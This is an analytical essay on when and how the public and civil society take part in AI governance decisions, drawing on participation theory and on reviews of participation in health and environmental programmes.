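# Public and Civil-Society Participation in AI Governance and Its Influence at the Planning and Implementation Stages

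## What public participation means and when it happens

Public participation is any arrangement through which people outside a deciding body can take part in or comment on its decision. For example, a town might hold a hearing about a new road, a ministry might post a draft law online for comment, or a company might convene a panel of users to discuss its rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that steer how organisations build and use AI. Here, the deciding body may be a parliament, a regulator or a developer. A common complaint is that these bodies ask for outside views only after settling the main choices, which a few well-placed actors have already shaped. Testing this complaint requires knowing who took part, when, how much power they had, and whether the outcome would have been different without them.

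### Who takes part, and how

The general public consists of people acting for themselves, as residents, workers, patients or users. Civil society consists of organised groups that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer bodies and research or advocacy nonprofits. Legal texts can combine the two. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions (text reproduced by LawPlayer), defines "the public" as natural or legal persons and their associations, which includes companies. Its narrower term, "the public concerned", covers people who are affected or likely to be affected by a decision, or who have an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements qualify automatically.

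That is a sensible way to decide who can take part in a hearing, but a poor way to measure how well the public is represented. An organisation with its own lawyers can follow a policy issue for years, while a resident who fills in one form cannot. The organisation's funders and members may also want different things from the population at large.

Consultation and deliberation are different forms of participation. In a consultation, a body asks for views but keeps the whole decision to itself. In a deliberation, participants, often chosen by lot, learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, trace deliberation to a dispute in political theory. One tradition collects people's preferences, often by having them rank options drawn up by experts, and combines the rankings mathematically. Deliberation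 theorists object that this ignores how people change their minds when they learn new information, so they bring small groups together to weigh the trade-offs first.

In lobbying, an organisation approaches a decision-maker on its own initiative to change a decision, often in meetings held without an open call. Both companies and nonprofits lobby. The Council of Europe's *Matrix of Civil Participation*, a planning aid for officials and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), lists campaigning and lobbying among NGO activities. Lobbying is therefore an activity, while "civil society" refers to a kind of actor that may engage in it. For example, a rights group might answer a consultation and later lobby the same officials.

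### Two scales of shared power

Researchers who study participation in AI have borrowed two scales from other fields, the older of which comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme that funded cities to plan and carry out the renewal of poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorted the kinds of participation she had seen there and in two other programmes into eight rungs, by how much power citizens had over the result.

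Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on advisory committees to win their support; in therapy, they treat the residents' attitudes as the problem. The next three rungs are tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. Consultation invites opinions, through surveys or hearings, with no assurance that anyone will consider them. Placation lets citizens advise, sometimes from a few seats on a board, while officials keep the right to judge the advice. Real power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where the two sides negotiate ground rules that neither can change alone. With delegated power, citizens hold a majority of seats or a veto, and with citizen control, they run the programme.

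Arnstein meant the ladder to provoke, and she conceded that a realistic version might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She still judged her own programme, Model Cities, harshly, placing most of its local programmes at placation or lower. About fifteen of the first seventy-five cities had achieved a significant degree of power-sharing, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands from residents. Writers on AI have adopted the ladder because, as *The urban right to AI* (2026) explains, it treats participation as a distribution of power rather than a count of who attended.

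The second scale is the Spectrum of Public Participation, published by the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2). Marty Rozelle, Lewis Michaelson and Doug Sarno developed it, and it dates from 1998, according to IAP2 Australasia's *IAP2 Spectrum Evolution*. Organisers use it to choose the public's role and announce that role in advance, so each level comes with a promise to the public. The wording below condenses the version in IAP2 (2018).

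| Level | What the organiser sets out to do | What the organiser promises |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give balanced, objective information | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so as to understand and consider their concerns | To reflect those concerns directly in the options, and report the influence |
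| Collaborate | Work as partners on each aspect, including drawing up options and picking one | To build advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Hand over the final decision | To carry out what the public decides |

"Consultation" means different things on the two scales. Arnstein's consultation comes with no commitment, whereas an agency that announces IAP2's "Consult" promises to explain what it did with the replies. The Spectrum also does not account for bad faith. As the Landscape Partnership notes in its guide to the tool, it shows participation only at its most constructive and leaves out what happens when an organiser breaks the promise. The level an agency announces therefore shows only what it promised, and a researcher still has to find out whether the agency kept that promise. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) apply the Spectrum to AI consultations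 in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and separately examine whether each government gave evidence of having used the comments.

IAP2 is revising the scale. It ran a survey on the proposals until 17 June (IAP2, 2026), and a working group submitted final recommendations in late July, according to JPW Communications' *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026). The recommendations would remove "Inform" as a level of participation, because one-way communication gives nobody influence over a decision. They would also rename "Consult" to "Providing Input", because "consult" carries legal weight in many countries. IAP2 had not adopted the changes when JPW Communications described them.

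### When participation happens

Neither scale measures when people take part. A hearing on whether to build a motorway and a hearing on the colour of its noise barriers are both on Arnstein's fourth rung. Arnstein knew that timing mattered, though. She remarked that people who get their information late in planning have little chance to affect the programme, and she quoted a consultant's report which found that most Model Cities had given little or no thought to how citizens would keep any influence once agencies began to carry out the plans.

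The upper levels of the Spectrum hint at when participation happens. "Involve" means working with the public throughout the process, and in an explainer from the City of Raleigh, participants at the "Collaborate" level help define the scope of the decision, which can only happen early. Level and stage are therefore somewhat linked at the top of the Spectrum, but not lower down. The level can also change within a single project, since organisers may set it afresh at each decision point, as Civic Canopy's *IAP2 Spectrum of Public Participation* (2025) advises. The solution is to record level and stage separately. The Council of Europe's matrix puts the steps of a decision on one axis and the level of participation on the other. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) similarly uses a database of participatory AI projects with one field for the degree of participation and another for the phase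 of the system's life.

Two stages are enough for most purposes. In the planning stage, the deciding body settles whether to act, what the problem is, which options to consider and what is in scope. In the implementation stage, officials or firms specify, carry out, enforce or revise an adopted plan, law or system. Model Cities separated the two stages, allowing one year to write a plan and five to carry it out. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006* (2006) also marks the boundary by obliging EU institutions to let the public take part in environmental plans and programmes "when all options are still open". Discretion means the range of choices still available to whoever decides at a given stage.

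The most contested decisions about AI concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Legislatures decide which of those choices become legal duties, as the EU has done in its AI Act and some American states have done in their own laws. Agencies then apply the laws. The European Commission's AI Office does this for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

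For example, a rule might require such developers to publish safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a test finds one. In the planning stage, lawmakers decide whether to impose this requirement, which models it covers, perhaps based on the computing power used in training or the developer's revenue, and which risks it covers. These might include help with making biological weapons or loss of human control over a system, and possibly discrimination or job losses. In the implementation stage, an agency or expert group sets the thresholds at which extra safeguards are required, writes the template that companies fill in, and decides who checks that a company followed its framework.

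Suppose a trade union and a biosecurity group both comment on the draft template. The union wants frameworks to cover job losses. If the law lists only catastrophic risks, officials have no power to grant this request, even if they find it persuasive. The biosecurity group wants a lower threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, which officials can grant because they are choosing the thresholds. Both groups took part at the same time and at the same level, but only the biosecurity group asked for something that was still undecided. Decisions made during implementation can still have large effects, since officials could exempt every existing model from the duty by setting the threshold high enough.

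Whether an activity counts as planning or implementation depends on the decision in question. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, explains how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, so it is part of implementing the Act. For a company that signs the code, drafting it was part of planning, because the drafters decided what the company must assess and document. The company's own safety framework then implements the code and plans the work of its testing team. Stages can also repeat during technical work. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) notes that developers routinely return to earlier steps after seeing the results of training a model.

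Participation can come late for one decision and early for another, so a stage label means little unless it names the decision. In an episode from Arnstein's article, Philadelphia wrote an application of more than 400 pages for a Model Cities grant, then called community leaders to a hasty meeting to endorse it. The meeting came very late for the application but early for the neighbourhood plan that the grant would pay for, and residents used the opportunity to rewrite the rules under which the city would draw up that plan.

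### Access, agreement and influence

Access means being present or heard in a process, whatever the effect. Influence means making the outcome different from what it would have been without the participant. Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Attendance lists and published comments document access, but they can easily be mistaken for evidence of influence.

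Researchers can better judge a group's influence by checking whether the outcome matches what the group wanted, but agreement with the outcome is still weak evidence. At a Model Cities meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six small playgrounds. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white part and two for the black part. Several black representatives objected, and an official responded with a long technical explanation of land costs. The residents then endorsed the proposal, even though federal observers could see fairer options within the budget. A researcher reading only the minutes would conclude that the residents had access and agreed with the outcome, but by Arnstein's account they had no effect on it.

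People also tailor what they ask for to what they think they can get. Many surveys in those years found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most. Arnstein objected that most of these women didn't know their options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. A city that built the playgrounds would have given residents almost exactly what they asked for, but it would also have shaped their requests beforehand by limiting the options they knew about.

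Counting how many of a group's requests appear in a final rule can give a misleading picture of its influence. Suppose a consumer group makes ten requests about a draft rule, and six appear in the final text, an apparent success rate of 60 per cent. If four of the six were already in the draft and large companies had also asked for the fifth, only one change seems to be the group's own work. But the group may have influenced more than that one. It could have persuaded officials to include some of the four before the draft appeared, or its support could have kept them in when others wanted them out.

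Stronger evidence comes from a record of the plan before and after the input, with some account of why it changed. Denver's planners had assumed that residents who bought from overpriced local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do, and the two sides agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. In Philadelphia, under threat of a neighbourhood protest, the city gave residents a couple of weeks to propose changes. It then copied their substitute section on participation into the application word for word, and the residents' organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the proposed policy committee. Arnstein uses the Denver case to illustrate consultation, which she classes as a form of tokenism. People with no formal power can evidently still change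 a plan, but they have no assurance that they will.

Responsiveness, the degree to which a deciding body acknowledges, answers and acts on the input it receives, is also distinct from influence. An agency can answer every comment without changing anything, or adopt a suggestion without mentioning where it came from. Mushkani therefore asks that a record of a participatory project name the decision points that participants influenced and the mechanism that turned their input into decisions, and treats a record without them as insufficiently documented.

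Concentration of influence, where a small share of participants accounts for most of the effect on the outcome, is hard to demonstrate for the same reason. To show it directly, a researcher would need to estimate the influence of every participant, including those who worked through private meetings. A list of who held the most meetings shows that access was concentrated, but whether influence was equally concentrated depends on what officials would have done without those meetings.

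## Why timing should matter and why the public is often asked late

Social scientists were arguing over how to detect influence well before Arnstein published her ladder of participation. In the 1950s, sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, while political scientists found that power was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, traced the disagreement to method, arguing that each group had started from assumptions that determined its answer in advance.

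### Power over the agenda

Robert Dahl, a political scientist who had studied New Haven, Connecticut, roughly measured a person's influence by how often they got a policy started, with or without opposition, or vetoed someone else's. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that such tests capture one face of power, but thought they miss the other, which people exercise when they uphold values and rules of procedure that keep an issue from becoming public at all. A researcher who counts decisions will not find those issues, because nobody decided them.

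One of their examples was a citizens' commission involved in New Haven's redevelopment. The commission neither initiated nor vetoed proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had virtually no power. But he also reported that the mayor, Richard Lee, was good at judging what the commission would accept. The commission may therefore have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike.

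A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, called the practice of confining decisions to safe issues "nondecision-making". They also discussed Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". If a president sends Congress only bills that most members already like, every bill will pass, but that doesn't show that he has power over Congress. They distrusted counts of participants too. In a sense, a farmer who sells 0.001 per cent of the wheat supply takes part in setting the price of wheat, just as General Motors takes part in setting the price of cars. Anyone who credits all participants with power will therefore always find that power is widely dispersed. It is similarly easy to mistake thousands of replies to a consultation for evidence that the public had power.

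The idea is hard to study, as its originators partly acknowledged. They wrote that when someone keeps an issue off the agenda completely, no decision on a specific issue will reveal it, which leaves researchers little to examine. Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* objected that the concept had never become a useful analytic tool and that the ordinary study of decisions could serve the same purpose. This objection is less damaging for public participation, because planning usually leaves records. Somebody writes the terms of reference, picks the options and drafts the consultation questions, and researchers can study each of these as a decision.

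Agenda control can also be measured. *Interest Group Influence and the Two Faces of Power* (Finger, 2019) studied teachers' unions in American states. It found that measures of a union's ability to set the agenda were more strongly related to policy outcomes, and to how influential stakeholders thought the union was, than measures of its engagement with legislators. Favourable policies may also make it easier for a union to set the agenda, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause. But it suggests that counts of meetings with politicians can miss much of what a strong group does.

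### Easy to change, hard to foresee

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described how control can come too late without anyone intending it, whereas agenda control usually implies that somebody gains from leaving the public out. He pointed out that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing about them and being able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

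*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Now the harms are obvious, but so much depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too. More study in 1908 might not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that early-stage technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them and build social and economic processes around them.

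Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that they could cheaply undo and to keep several options open. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody in 1908 could have known how much flexibility to pay for. The cost of monitoring air pollution was as hard to foresee as the pollution itself. He also doubts that people must either act before they know a technology's effects or wait until it is hard to change. In 1990, for example, nobody could predict every consequence of adopting electric cars, but he thought that people could forecast them much more accurately than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the consequences of the car. If Croy is right, many technologies pass through a middle period when people know something about the effects and can still change a good deal. Public participation might then achieve more during that period than before or after it.

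### Upstream engagement and who controls the door

In Britain, the argument for asking the public early grew out of controversies over science, including mad cow disease and genetically modified crops. Wilsdon and Willis (2004) set it out in *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the London think tank Demos. Scientists had tried educating the public and then holding dialogues with it, but neither had been enough. The pamphlet called for "upstream" engagement, or opening up innovation at an early stage. Wilsdon later explained on openDemocracy that the aim was to hear public voices while they could still influence scientific priorities.

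Wilsdon and Willis wanted the public to discuss more than risk. People also want to know who owns a new technology, who benefits from it and what purposes it will serve. Such questions partly avoid Collingridge's dilemma, because people can say what they want a technology to do without forecasting its side effects. Late engagement may leave no room for these questions. According to *Moving engagement upstream* (2007), an article on nanotechnology, engagement may be merely token, even if nobody intended that, when it comes after commercial or other constraints have locked in the significant decisions. Demos itself seems to have grown less sure of early engagement as a remedy. A review of its follow-up report, *Uncertainties about public engagement*, found the tone much more uncertain than in the 2004 pamphlet.

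Asking the public early doesn't determine who controls the discussion. In *Finding the Spaces for Change* (2006), John Gaventa, a political scientist who studies citizen participation, distinguished three kinds of space in which people make decisions. In a closed space, officials or experts decide among themselves. In an invited space, an authority asks others to join. People without formal power create a claimed space, or force their way into one, for example through a campaign or protest. Gaventa expected whoever creates a space to have more power within it.

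A developer's internal meeting about whether to release a model is a closed space, while a regulator's call for comments is an invited one. A union that organises its own hearing on AI at work has claimed a space, though the regulator can ignore the hearing. One kind of space can turn into another, as Philadelphia's invited meeting did once residents threatened to protest.

### Why a few participants may account for most of the influence

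Even an open invitation may attract only a few interests. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation. When a group wins a favourable policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to obtain it. A self-interested member will pay for the effort alone only if their own share of the gain exceeds the whole cost. That is much more likely in a small group with large stakes than in a large group whose members each have little to gain.

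Suppose a proposed rule would cost three AI developers €20 million each and be worth €1 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain €100 million in total, and the developers would lose €60 million. Suppose a campaign costing €1 million would win the dispute for whichever side ran it. Any one developer could pay for the whole campaign and still come out €19 million ahead. A member of the public who did so would spend €1 million to gain €1. The public could raise the money if everyone gave one cent, but each person does better by leaving it to the others.

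Olson knew that large groups sometimes organise. Unions and professional associations can offer members something that non-members don't get, such as insurance or a journal, and use the fees to pay for lobbying. Foundations and committed donors also support groups whose work mostly benefits other people. Olson's argument therefore allows for civil-society groups, but it gives a reason to ask who funds them. It also bears on timing, because a company with a lot at stake can employ someone to follow a policy before any draft exists, whereas most people learn about it when a consultation opens, if they learn about it at all. The company may keep this advantage after a law passes, when news coverage has faded and officials are writing technical rules.

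Officials also need information that firms hold. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that, early in a technology's development, its consequences may be known only to those closely involved in the work. A regulator who wants to know what a safety test would cost may have to ask the company that would run it. The company can gain influence from this without lying, by choosing which questions to study and which answers to volunteer.

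Collingridge was also concerned about outside experts. As Genus and Stirling explain, he thought that large organisations and governments commission much of the expertise, that funding favours some interests over others, and that a few experts can dominate a field. His example was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure. Whoever supplies the evidence for an exposure limit can affect many people's health, even if setting the limit looks like a technical detail of implementation. Officials can rely less on such experts by paying for independent research, if they can get the data.

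Another theory is elite capture, in which a body invites the public to participate but well-placed members of the community take control of an arrangement meant for everyone, or take most of the benefits. They are more likely to have the free time, education and contacts that participation requires, and officials who need a community representative often choose someone they already know. Siddiqui (2014), in *Annotated bibliography on participatory consultations*, distinguishes two forms of exclusion that can produce elite capture. Some people are never invited, while others attend but have their opinions stifled. An attendance list might reveal the first form, but it doesn't record who felt unable to speak.

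Elite capture can also happen within civil society. A panel on AI might reserve a seat for the public and give it to an experienced advocate from the capital. That person may represent people well and will probably understand the documents better than a newcomer, so prominence alone doesn't show capture. To detect it, a researcher would have to compare the advocate's choices with those the people they represent would make after learning about the issue.

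### An invented shortlist

An invented example shows how early choices limit later ones. A government can adopt one of six rules, worth 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 to the public. Planners shortlist the rules worth 4 and 0, then hold a consultation. However persuasive the replies are, the public can get a rule worth 4 at most. If the public had taken part before the planners made the shortlist, it could have got the rule worth 10.

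Now suppose the plan leaves all six rules open. Late consultation can again secure 10, even though its timing is unchanged. Influence therefore depends on how much discretion remains at a stage, whatever the stage is called.

But discretion sets only an upper limit on influence. If the planners would otherwise have chosen the rule worth 0, a consultation that moves them to the rule worth 4 makes a difference of 4. If they would have chosen the rule worth 4 anyway, the consultation makes no difference, even though the result is the same and the public may be pleased with it.

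The chance of persuading officials matters too. Suppose officials will choose the rule worth 0 unless the public persuades them otherwise. Early participants have a 30 per cent chance of securing a rule worth 10, for an expected gain of 3. Late participants can point to harm that has since occurred, so they have a 90 per cent chance of securing a rule worth 4, for an expected gain of 3.6. Asking late works better here despite the shortlist, as it does whenever late participants are more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as early ones.

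Officials can sometimes reopen a shortlist, although Collingridge described late control as costly and slow. Suppose the best rule is worth 10 to the public and the best rule on the shortlist is worth 4. If the delay and wasted work of reopening the choice reduce the benefit of the best rule by 3, the public still gets 7, more than the shortlisted rule offers. If they reduce it by 7, the public gets only 3 and does better with the shortlisted rule. Discretion can therefore shrink gradually as people invest in a plan, even if nobody formally closes the other options.

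### The case for asking late and the danger of asking early

People can usually say more about a system they have used than about one they have to imagine. A tenant who is asked whether a city should use an algorithm to allocate housing must guess how it would work. After a rejection, the same tenant may be able to point to an incorrect income figure in the file that the designers don't know about. Denver's residents could correct the planners about local shops for much the same reason.

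Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, acknowledges that participants struggle to evaluate an AI system during design because its effects often appear only after long use. He also describes a Danish study of AI in electronic health records, in which the system imposed a new way of collecting data although the clinicians' existing methods had been sufficient. The clinicians experienced the problem directly but had no real means of recourse, so they devised workarounds. Knowledge gained after deployment is of little use if nobody has the discretion to act on it.

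Early participants can help preserve that discretion. Gautam wants people to set up accountability arrangements together before anyone develops or deploys a system. These could include a review date and a right to stop using the system. In the shortlist example, people who couldn't yet tell which rule was worth 10 could still ask the planners to keep all six open. Collingridge also wanted public scrutiny to continue after adoption, even if it meant reversing deep commitments. Early participation may therefore be most useful when it leaves some decisions for later.

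But participation that looks early can lend legitimacy to a decision already made. Genus and Stirling report criticism that engagement exercises remain marginal while key commitments are made elsewhere, often even earlier. Exercises that authorities design and invite people to join may then reinforce those commitments instead of opening them to question. Gautam raises a similar concern about AI projects in which participants suggest improvements to a system but have no say over whether to build it. Their involvement can help the developer win acceptance.

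*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that generally come before the design stage, including whether the problem needs AI at all, whether good data exist and whether the solution is feasible. A developer could hold public workshops from the first day of design and still never ask the public those questions. To judge whether the workshops were really early, one would need to know what the developer would have done if the participants had rejected the project.

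### What each theory predicts

Some of these theories overlap, and a single case may fit several, but they predict different things about who participates and what changes as a result.

| Theory | What researchers should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting power | Options that threaten powerful groups disappear before consultation begins | Those options regularly reach consultation and remain viable |
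| Dilemma of control | Early participants cannot foresee the main effects; later ones can, but change has become expensive | Early participants foresee the main effects, or officials change course cheaply later on |
| Upstream engagement | Early participants change a technology's purposes or research priorities | These stay the same even when early participants have a genuine chance to change them |
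| Gaventa's spaces | Hosts' questions limit what invited participants can change, while people who claim a space can raise other questions | Invited participants change the questions just as often |
| Olson's argument | Small groups with large stakes participate more than large groups whose members each have little at stake | Large groups organise just as readily without donors or special benefits for members |
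| Dependence on information | Firms have most influence where officials lack other sources, and less once officials have their own | Firms have just as much influence where officials hold independent data |
| Elite capture | Well-connected people control public seats and make choices that differ from those of the people they represent | Representatives' choices closely match those people's informed preferences |

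The theories also give different reasons why holding a consultation earlier may not be enough. Olson's argument implies that firms may still dominate the replies, while Collingridge's implies that the public may not yet know what to ask for. The idea of upstream engagement gives more reason to expect early consultation to help, provided that participants can discuss purposes as well as risks. To separate the effect of timing from that of officials' discretion, researchers need to compare late consultations held while many options are open with early ones held when few are. They can't identify these cases by date alone, so they also need a record of which options officials were still willing and able to choose.

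## Reviews of participation in health and environmental programmes

The clearest figures on when people take part in decisions come from health programmes in low- and middle-income countries, where researchers conducting systematic reviews have sorted hundreds of published articles by stage. In a systematic review, researchers set a question and rules for which studies to include, search several databases with set terms, and extract the same information from every study that qualifies. Publishing the rules makes it harder for reviewers to pick only the studies that suit them.

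*Community Participation in Health Systems Research* (George, Mehra and colleagues, 2015) reviews 260 English-language, peer-reviewed articles published between January 2000 and May 2012. The researchers searched four databases and found 3,092 articles after removing duplicates. Two reviewers independently read each title and abstract, and immediately excluded an article only if both rejected it. The lead researcher and the team discussed the doubtful cases. They then read 522 articles in full and selected the 260 from these.

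The team then recorded whether community members took part in each of five activities: identifying and defining the problem, defining the intervention, implementing it, managing its resources, and monitoring and evaluating it. Only four articles described communities taking part in all five activities, and about a third described just one.

### What the 95 and 18 per cent measure

Communities helped to implement the intervention in 247 of the 260 articles (95 per cent) and to identify and define the problem in 46 (18 per cent). Part of this gap arose because George and colleagues included an intervention only if communities had a substantial part in implementing or monitoring it, beyond early consultation about its design. The 95 per cent therefore doesn't show how common it is for communities to help implement health programmes in general. Even among these programmes, which relied on communities,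 few articles reported that communities had helped to define the problem.

Planning also includes choosing how to address a problem, and half of the articles (131) described communities helping to define the intervention. Between 50 and 68 per cent of the articles reported some community involvement in planning, depending on how many of the 131 are also among the 46. Quoting only the 95 and 18 per cent figures therefore understates how often communities took part in planning.

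Communities can help implement a programme without having much power over it. Health promotion was the most common area, with 202 articles, and outsiders often chose both the problem and the design while communities helped with delivery. Communities had more say in programmes that distributed ivermectin, a drug used against river blindness, where they chose the distributors and decided when, where and how to hand out the drug. But across the whole sample, only 31 per cent of articles described communities managing resources, and 24 per cent described them monitoring or evaluating the work. Both activities can happen late in a programme, so communities mostly lacked control at late stages as well as early ones.

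Another review, *The community as an active part in the implementation of interventions*, applies the same five headings to tuberculosis research and reports a very different result, with more participation in identifying problems than in implementing solutions.

| What communities took part in | General health articles (260) | Tuberculosis articles (175) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 18% | 63% |
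| Defining the intervention | 50% | 37% |
| Implementing the intervention | 95% | 52% |
| Managing resources | 31% | 25% |
| Monitoring and evaluating | 24% | 34% |

Some of the difference may come from wording, because the tuberculosis reviewers' first heading also covered identifying needs and risk factors. Residents who helped researchers find out why local people caught tuberculosis could count under it, even if someone else had already chosen tuberculosis as the problem to work on. So the 18 per cent is not a general rate for health research or for other fields.

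Both reviews also depend on what researchers chose to publish. George and colleagues acknowledge that studies may have involved communities in ways the articles didn't report. Reporting on participation is often thin. *Community engagement in health services research on soil-transmitted helminthiasis in Asia Pacific*, a review of ten studies of intestinal worms, found that most reported health outcomes without describing how far communities had taken part. When an article doesn't mention early participation, a reviewer can't tell whether it was absent or just unreported.

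### Asking the people involved

Owusu (2014), in *Community participation in malaria control strategy of intersectoral collaboration in Ghana*, studied a government strategy that was supposed to bring communities into malaria policy. He interviewed 80 people in Ahafo-Ano South, a poor rural district, in 2009 and 2010, and held four focus groups.

Of the 20 local health staff interviewed, 15 questioned how much communities took part in planning. A district malaria control officer said staff consulted residents when necessary but didn't always act on residents' decisions. The other five believed communities had taken part, and some pointed to representatives who attended meetings or sat on health committees. The two groups may have largely agreed on the facts. The five were satisfied with the access communities had, while many of the 15 described a lack of influence.

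Of the 60 community members, 46 were dissatisfied with their part in the process. The head of a women traders' association complained that the health committees involved residents only after deciding what support to ask them for. The other 14 were content with consultation alone. One taxi driver thought malaria was too complex for residents to be left to make the decisions. Some of the 14 may have been content because they had never had a say in planning and did not expect one.

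The officials' answers deserve some weight, since officials had a reason to present their programme favourably. But Owusu studied one district, which he chose partly because he knew the language and could expect cooperation. His figures record people's perceptions of the process, so they don't show how the malaria plans would have differed if residents had joined earlier.

*Community Participation in Primary Healthcare in the South Sudan Boma Health Initiative* (Belaid, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2022) looks for evidence of participation in the text of the initiative's policy. The government launched the initiative in 2016 to provide basic care in the boma, the smallest unit of local government. Ministry staff had visited Cuba, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Turkey to learn from their health systems. The policy also mentions input from communities, but not which communities gave it or what needs they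 described. Local committees were to implement the programme but had no clear role in deciding its direction.

Officials may have held meetings that the document doesn't mention, and Belaid and colleagues did no fieldwork to check. The policy did give communities some discretion later, letting them nominate health workers, appraise them and recommend replacing those who didn't turn up. But even this depended on money the programme lacked, and as of 2021 the government had neither trained the health workers nor put them on the national payroll.

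### Early participation in environmental programmes

The environmental literature describes a similar pattern, with less quantitative evidence. *Stakeholder participation for environmental management* (Reed, 2008) recommends considering participation as early as possible and continuing it throughout a decision. Current Conservation's *Best Practice Stakeholder Participation for Conservation* gives the same advice and states that stakeholders typically join decisions only at implementation, after others have identified and prepared the project.

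Reed's claim that involvement typically comes late is weaker evidence than a percentage from a known sample. He derived his recommendations through grounded theory analysis, in which a researcher builds general categories from the material instead of scoring each study against fixed questions. This is a reasonable way to collect lessons from experience, but it can't establish how often late involvement happens. Reed was also writing about stakeholders, people who can affect a decision or be affected by it, rather than the wider public.

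Reed (2008) found that researchers had rarely tested the claims made for participation, although there was some evidence that it could improve environmental decisions by bringing in more information. He also warned that it could reinforce existing privileges and discourage people from voicing minority views. In *A theory of participation*, Reed, Vella and colleagues (2018) concluded that neither who starts a process nor how they engage people necessarily predicts the outcome. They found that power influences outcomes, and that participation may be inappropriate where there are too few resources or earlier attempts have failed.

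*Lessons from community participation in primary health care and water resource governance* (Hove, D'Ambruoso et al., 2022) reviewed 21 articles and reports on participation in South Africa, 11 on health committees attached to clinics and 10 on bodies that manage rivers and irrigation. Water users took part early, during planning, whereas health committees joined at implementation, mostly in supporting roles and with limited influence over services. In greater Cape Town, for instance, committee members helped with health campaigns and the daily running of clinics but didn't set the agenda or identify problems.

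Committees became more common without gaining influence. In 2008, 60 per cent of primary care facilities reported having a committee. By 2019, five of the nine provinces had one at every clinic, but Hove and colleagues still judged the committees tokenistic on Arnstein's ladder.

They reached the same judgement about water governance, even though it had started earlier and its bodies were more autonomous and better funded than the health committees. In the Inkomati river basin, public involvement began in 1997, but it was mainly white farmers who took an active role in setting up the new bodies. Organisers held meetings in expensive hotels and resorts, far from the rural areas where many black residents lived. An advisory committee disbanded as soon as it had made its recommendations, which left the new board less accountable.

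This is evidence that moving participation earlier is not enough, but it is not evidence against early participation. Hove and colleagues followed no set protocol and didn't assess the quality of the studies they used. The two sectors also differ in far more than when participation took place, so nobody can say how the water bodies would have performed if officials had consulted users later.

### Elite capture and the difficulty of measuring it

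Hove and colleagues attribute part of the failure in water governance to elite capture. Commercial farmers dominated emerging farmers in one river forum, and some participants concealed information for their own gain. George and colleagues similarly found that a few local leaders and officials took control of some health projects, and Luyet (2012) lists strengthening an already important stakeholder as a risk of participation in environmental programmes.

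These accounts describe elite capture but do not measure how much the elites gained. In water management, a researcher could measure this by comparing the water each group received with the amount it was due. Hove and colleagues report something close to this for the Letaba water association, where most users, especially small-scale farmers from groups that had no vote under apartheid, received less water than they had paid for and were entitled to. This shortfall is consistent with elite capture, but drought or leaking canals could also have caused it, so showing capture would also require knowing who received the missing water.

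Voting rules may make capture harder. The Vaalharts association gave every member one vote and addressed the representation of women, and more women joined its management committee. Farm workers still took little part despite the equal votes, because they were poorly organised and had lost touch with their representatives.

Communities sometimes put a problem on the agenda without being invited to, while implementation stays with governments. *Grassroots Governance for Sustainable Environmental Planning* (Gonzalez Benson and Juárez, 2026) describes how residents of Manila Bay in the Philippines sued several government agencies over pollution in 1999. The Supreme Court ordered the agencies to clean up the bay in 2008, and the government finished a master plan in 2022.

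Gonzalez Benson and Juárez also argue that environmental participation is usually limited to decision-making, with implementation left to government. This seems to contradict Current Conservation, but they use "implementation" to mean formal responsibility for carrying out a plan, often with pay. Villagers who volunteer to hand out medicine help with implementation in George and colleagues' sense, but they have no such formal responsibility. In the Philippines, elected neighbourhood governments called barangays do have official duties and budgets. Even so, Gonzalez Benson and Juárez concluded from the text of the Manila Bay plan that it passed responsibilities down to barangays without enough power, money or knowledge.

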